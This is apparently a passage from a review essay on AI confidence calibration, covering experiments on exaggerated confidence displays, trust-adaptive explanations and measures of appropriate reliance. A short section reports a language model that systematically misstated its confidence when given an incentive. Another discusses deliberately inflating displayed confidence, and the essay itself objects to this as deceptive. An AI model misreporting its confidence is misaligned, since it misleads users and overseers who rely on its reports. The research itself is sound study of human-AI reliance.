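Miscalibration is usually milder than this. A steadily overconfident assistant still gives its better answers higher scores, whereas on these seven puzzles the scores were reversed. Each participant also saw both kinds of puzzle in one session. Of the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, the label matched whether the answer was correct on eight, about what chance would produce. So nobody in the experiment used a calibrated AI or a consistently overconfident one. The results show that people believe confidence labels and do worse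 when the labels are wrong, but not how much harm a steady 10 points of overconfidence does. The two sets of puzzles also had different items, always in the same order, and Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty or practice may have affected the comparison.

Better-calibrated confidence scores don't always help. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) review earlier studies, including one by Cao and colleagues in which confidence scores helped users whether or not the scores were calibrated. Nalisnick and colleagues favour Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez's explanation that users know things the AI doesn't.

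Suppose an AI gives two equally large groups of patients an 80% chance of infection. In the first group, the doctor also suspects an infection, and 70% of the patients have one. In the second, she doubts it, and 90% have one. The AI is perfectly calibrated because 80% of the patients overall are infected. But a doctor who sensibly becomes more confident when the AI agrees with her will be more confident that patients in the first group are infected, even though infection is more common in the second.

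*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proposes a stricter standard that rules this out. An outcome should become more likely whenever the user and the AI are both more confident in it. If that holds, there is a best policy for using the AI in which more confidence from either side never makes the user less willing to act. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) adds that a learner can then find the best policy with fewer serious mistakes. To meet this standard, a deployer has to ask users how confident they are before showing them the AI's answer, and check the AI's calibration separately for confident and unconfident users.

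### Exaggerating on purpose

*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested making an AI's confidence deliberately uncalibrated. Participants answered 32 two-option questions about the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, whether a comment was sarcastic, or a person's income. They marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the AI's position on the same slider, and could then move their own. They knew that the AI was about 80% accurate but never learned which answers were right. The AI's advice was really the average answer of earlier participants, and its original confidence was roughly calibrated.

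People left their answer unchanged about half the time. The researchers fitted a model of this behaviour in two stages, each a small neural network:

1. The activation model predicts whether a person will move at all, using her first answer, the AI's confidence and details such as her age.
2. The integration model predicts how far she will move if she does.

This gave them simulated users on whom they could test different ways of displaying the AI's confidence. They searched for the values of α and β that led to the best final answers in this formula:

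log-odds(displayed confidence) = β + α × log-odds(real confidence)

The formula has the same form as the recalibration formula, but here it moves the displayed confidence away from the AI's track record. Stanford HAI's *"Worse" AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* (2022) gives the example of 70% displayed as 80%. With α = 1, this requires β = 0.54, which also turns 60% into 72% and 90% into 94%. The best setting had a large β, so the display showed some confidence even when the AI was nearly guessing. Vodrahalli and colleagues take this to mean that people ignore advice below a certain level of confidence.

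They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly showed them either the AI's real confidence or the exaggerated version. According to Stanford HAI, exaggeration raised people's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points. The gains in this American experiment were larger for paintings and cities, where the AI was right about nine times in ten, than for sarcasm and income, where it was right 78% of the time. In a repeat with British participants, exaggeration raised accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

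Exaggeration worked because people were ignoring an AI that was better than they were. Suppose a user is right on 70% of two-option questions and an AI on 80%, with independent errors. They disagree on 38 questions out of 100, and the AI is right on 24 of those. If she switches to its answer half the time they disagree, she gets 75 questions right. If a bolder display leads her to switch 70% of the time, she gets 77.

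With an AI that is right only 60% of the time, the same display lowers her score. She and the AI now disagree on 46 questions, and she is right on 28 of those. She gets 65 answers right if she switches to the AI's answer in half of the disagreements, and 63 if she switches in 70% of them.

### When exaggeration stops helping

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Exaggerating the AI's confidence by formula keeps its answers ranked in the same order, while the miscalibrated scores in the puzzle experiment reversed that order. The puzzle experiment also supports the idea behind exaggeration, because users rejected most of the AI's correct answers when its confidence was low, even though it was about twice as accurate as they were.

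Giving an AI too little weight can sometimes help users. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) models users who overlook how much of the AI's evidence they already have. These users count the shared evidence twice, so trusting the AI a little less than it deserves can protect them. An assistant that exaggerated to make up for their low trust would remove that protection.

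A narrower kind of exaggeration aims only to correct for how people misread numbers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) starts from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people misjudge probabilities. If people treat a displayed 90% as an 80% chance, the AI should display 90% when the real chance is 80%. This is easier to defend because it aims to give the user an accurate belief, but it still misleads anyone who reads the number correctly.

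The gain from exaggerating the AI's confidence should shrink if users learn what the displayed numbers mean. An "80%" that is right 70% of the time is a consistent bias, like the larger one that Li and Steyvers' participants learned to correct in 50 judgements. A user who corrected for it perfectly would do as well as she would with calibrated scores, but one who only lost trust, as people in the city-photo experiments did when they learned that their AI was overconfident, would do worse.

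Nobody seems to have tested how people respond over time to an AI that exaggerates its confidence on purpose. Vodrahalli and colleagues list as a limitation their assumption that people's behaviour didn't change during the study. Dhuliawala and colleagues found that participants kept betting less long after a run of confident mistakes, but say this doesn't contradict the earlier result because of that assumption. A test would need to show outcomes over several weeks to two groups, one given exaggerated confidence scores and the other calibrated ones. If the exaggerated group's lead disappeared, its users would have corrected for the exaggeration, and if the group fell behind, they would have lost trust.

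Exaggerated confidence would last longest with the users who are least able to check it, because they would take a long time to notice. By the formula used earlier, it takes about 109 answers displayed at 80% confidence to detect that only 70% are right. The casual user would need more than a year to see that many, while fifty employees who pooled their logs would need less than two weeks.

An AI that overstates its confidence could also make its users overconfident, since people's own confidence moved toward the AI's in the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues. The AI would then have to display even more confidence to persuade them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) argues that such an AI instead improves its users' calibration, so the effect is still in dispute.

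### The honesty objection

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users. They say the method isn't suitable for practical use yet, and that they wanted to show why designers should study how people use AI advice. Responding to the worry that an overconfident AI could talk someone into a mistake, Zou, the senior researcher, told Stanford HAI that such errors are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that a calibrated AI can't prevent them if people ignore its vague advice.

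This is a good answer to the objection that exaggeration does harm on average, but it doesn't address the objection that exaggeration is deceptive. It also overlooks users who weigh advice well. Suppose a user who judges her own accuracy correctly is 75% sure of an answer, and the AI is 70% confident in the opposite answer. If their evidence is independent, her answer has a 56% chance of being right, so she should keep it. If the display exaggerates the AI's confidence to 80%, she will calculate that her answer has a 43% chance of being right and switch. The display therefore helps people who under-use the AI but leads people who use it properly to make worse decisions.

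The deployer could use an honest statement instead of exaggeration. In the example with the 80% AI, the assistant could add, "When users and this assistant disagreed, it was right 63% of the time." This also encourages people who underuse advice to switch, and users who already weigh advice well lose nothing by reading it. The exercises that Ma and colleagues used to calibrate people's own confidence are another honest way to make overconfident users more open to good advice. An experiment could compare both methods with exaggeration.

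Distortion is also a problem when the deployer hasn't chosen it. *The Confidence Game* (2026) gave a language model an incentive to misstate its confidence in a game about delegating decisions. The model distorted its confidence at nearly every level of belief, always in the same direction, even though the set-up guaranteed that its beliefs were calibrated. Most of the resulting loss came from information that even a sophisticated user couldn't recover.

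A user can correct for a display that always turns 70% into 80%, because each displayed number stands for one real number, but she can't correct for one that shows 95% whether the real confidence is 60% or 90%. A formula that heavily exaggerates confidence can have the same effect once the display rounds the numbers. With α = 1 and β = 2, on a scale with steps of 10, real confidence levels of 50%, 60% and 70% all appear as 90%, and 80% and 90% both appear as 100%.

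### Adapting to each user's trust

A deployer can also give users more to think about when their trust is very high or very low, without changing the confidence scores. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this in *Adjust for Trust* with 30 questions per person. For each question, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Graduates answered science questions with two options, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms.

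The calibrated AI was right 71% of the time. The overconfident AI, which only the graduates used, stated the same range of confidence but was right 64% of the time. Trust strongly affected whether doctors accepted the AI's diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise.

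The researchers then had the AI add an explanation only at these moments:

| User's trust | What the AI added | Effect on the main error | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | Three or four sentences supporting its answer | Under-reliance fell by 13–31% | Rose by 10–19% |
| Above 8 | One or two reasons it might be wrong | Over-reliance fell by 10–23% | Rose by 8–20% |

These figures cover only the moments of low or high trust, so the gains over the whole session were smaller. Always showing explanations worked less well. Supporting explanations on every question made the doctors less accurate, and counter-arguments on every question made users of the overconfident AI do worse when their trust was high.

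The supporting explanations helped most with the overconfident AI, and persuasion alone can't easily explain this. The graduates got 67% of the questions right on their own. If their errors were independent of the AI's, the AI was right in only about 47% of the cases where they disagreed, so just following it more often would not have helped. The explanations must have helped people see which of its answers were right, at least on these questions.

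Two further tests slowed people down without giving them new information. A mandatory 10-second pause when trust was high reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, some participants saw a false message that the AI was thinking, which had little effect.

The method would be hard to copy in a deployed assistant because the AI needs to know how much the user trusts it, which participants reported after every question. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the record of each session instead, but their best estimate correlated only 0.51 with the ratings, and no method reliably identified moments of high or low trust.

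The simulated AI also made its mistakes at random, so several errors in a row did little to predict whether it would get the next question right. A real assistant may make a run of errors because the user has moved to a kind of task it does badly, and her low trust may then be right. If so, arguing harder for its answers would make things worse. It would be safer for the assistant to add supporting arguments only when trust has fallen below what its record on that kind of task justifies. Srinivasan and Thomason similarly note that high trust is less of a problem when the AI is much better than the user. They also advise deployers to tell users that the assistant is modelling their trust.

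### What to show, and when to show outcomes

Before choosing how to display the AI's advice, the deployer should ask whether to show it at all. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* recommends withholding the advice when the AI is too weak, showing it when the user and the AI can improve on each other, and letting the AI decide alone once it is strong enough. The boundaries between these cases are hard to find in practice. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a system that decides who should answer must identify where each does better, which it can't fully do when the user relies on information the system doesn't have.

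If people do see the advice, it should come with a calibrated confidence percentage. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six additions to an AI that helped people plan meals for diabetes, with 18 people trying each one. Showing the AI's confidence next to an estimate of the user's own confidence raised accuracy (p = 0.004).

Another of the six was a chart of the AI's and the user's performance over time, and its effect on accuracy was not quite significant (p = 0.092). With 18 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The chart showed how well the AI was doing, but users need to know how often it is right at each level of confidence. A record sorted by confidence level ("of the last 200 answers marked 90%, 171 were right") would show this, and the deployer can keep separate records for easy and difficult work.

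An explanation is worth adding if the user can check it. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%, while the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched. General explanations may do harm. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who read a language model's explanations recovered from 16% of the AI's errors, compared with 38% for people who saw its probabilities. That difference just missed significance (p = 0.055), so the evidence of harm is tentative.

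Users should start seeing outcomes early, because students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues relied heavily on the AI from the first conversations. An organisation can give new users twenty or thirty practice questions with known answers before they use the assistant for real work. The practice should show users whether the advice they rejected was correct, since they often don't find this out in ordinary work.

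A single outcome can mislead users. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) reports that feedback generally increased trust and performance over time. But when people trusted the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, their trust fell on the next question and their accuracy suffered. The assistant could show each outcome next to its running record, so a user who sees a mistake also sees that it was the fourth in 40 answers.

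### Telling correction from distrust

Deployers need to know more than whether a warning or new display leads people to accept fewer wrong answers, because people who distrust everything also accept fewer wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) avoids this problem by defining reliance as appropriate only if people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses two measures for this. Relative AI reliance is how often people whose initial answer was wrong switch to correct advice, which is the hit rate from the earlier accuracy formula. Relative self-reliance is how often people whose initial answer was right reject wrong advice, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

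In this invented example, users are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions and the assistant on 75%, with independent errors. The deployer adds a note about overconfidence, and users might respond in either of two ways:

| | Before the note | After, if users correct | After, if users only distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Relative self-reliance | 50% | 70% | 70% |
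| Wrong advice accepted | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Final answers right | 73.5% | 76.5% | 70.5% |

A deployer who measured only how often users accept wrong advice would see the same improvement in both cases, although the note helps users in one case and harms them in the other.

To calculate these measures, the deployer needs to record people's answers before they see the advice, on at least a sample of questions whose outcomes it will learn. It should also introduce the note to half of the users first, so that it doesn't mistake a change in the questions for an effect of the note. Detecting a drop in relative AI reliance from 70% to 50% takes about 73 cases in each half where the user's first answer was wrong and the assistant was right, or about 240 questions per half in this example.

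The deployer can also ask users how likely they think the assistant is to be right, for a few answers at each confidence level. Fitting the recalibration formula to their replies gives the two values that Li and Steyvers estimated, baseline trust and sensitivity, which the deployer can compare with those from the assistant's own record. Users who correct for the assistant's bias will have values close to those from the record. Users who have stopped paying attention to the confidence will have a sensitivity near zero. Participants who never learned to use the reversed AI had a sensitivity of 0.01, compared with −2.15 for those who did. These users need a clearer record of how often the assistant is right at each confidence level, because another warning would only lower their trust further.
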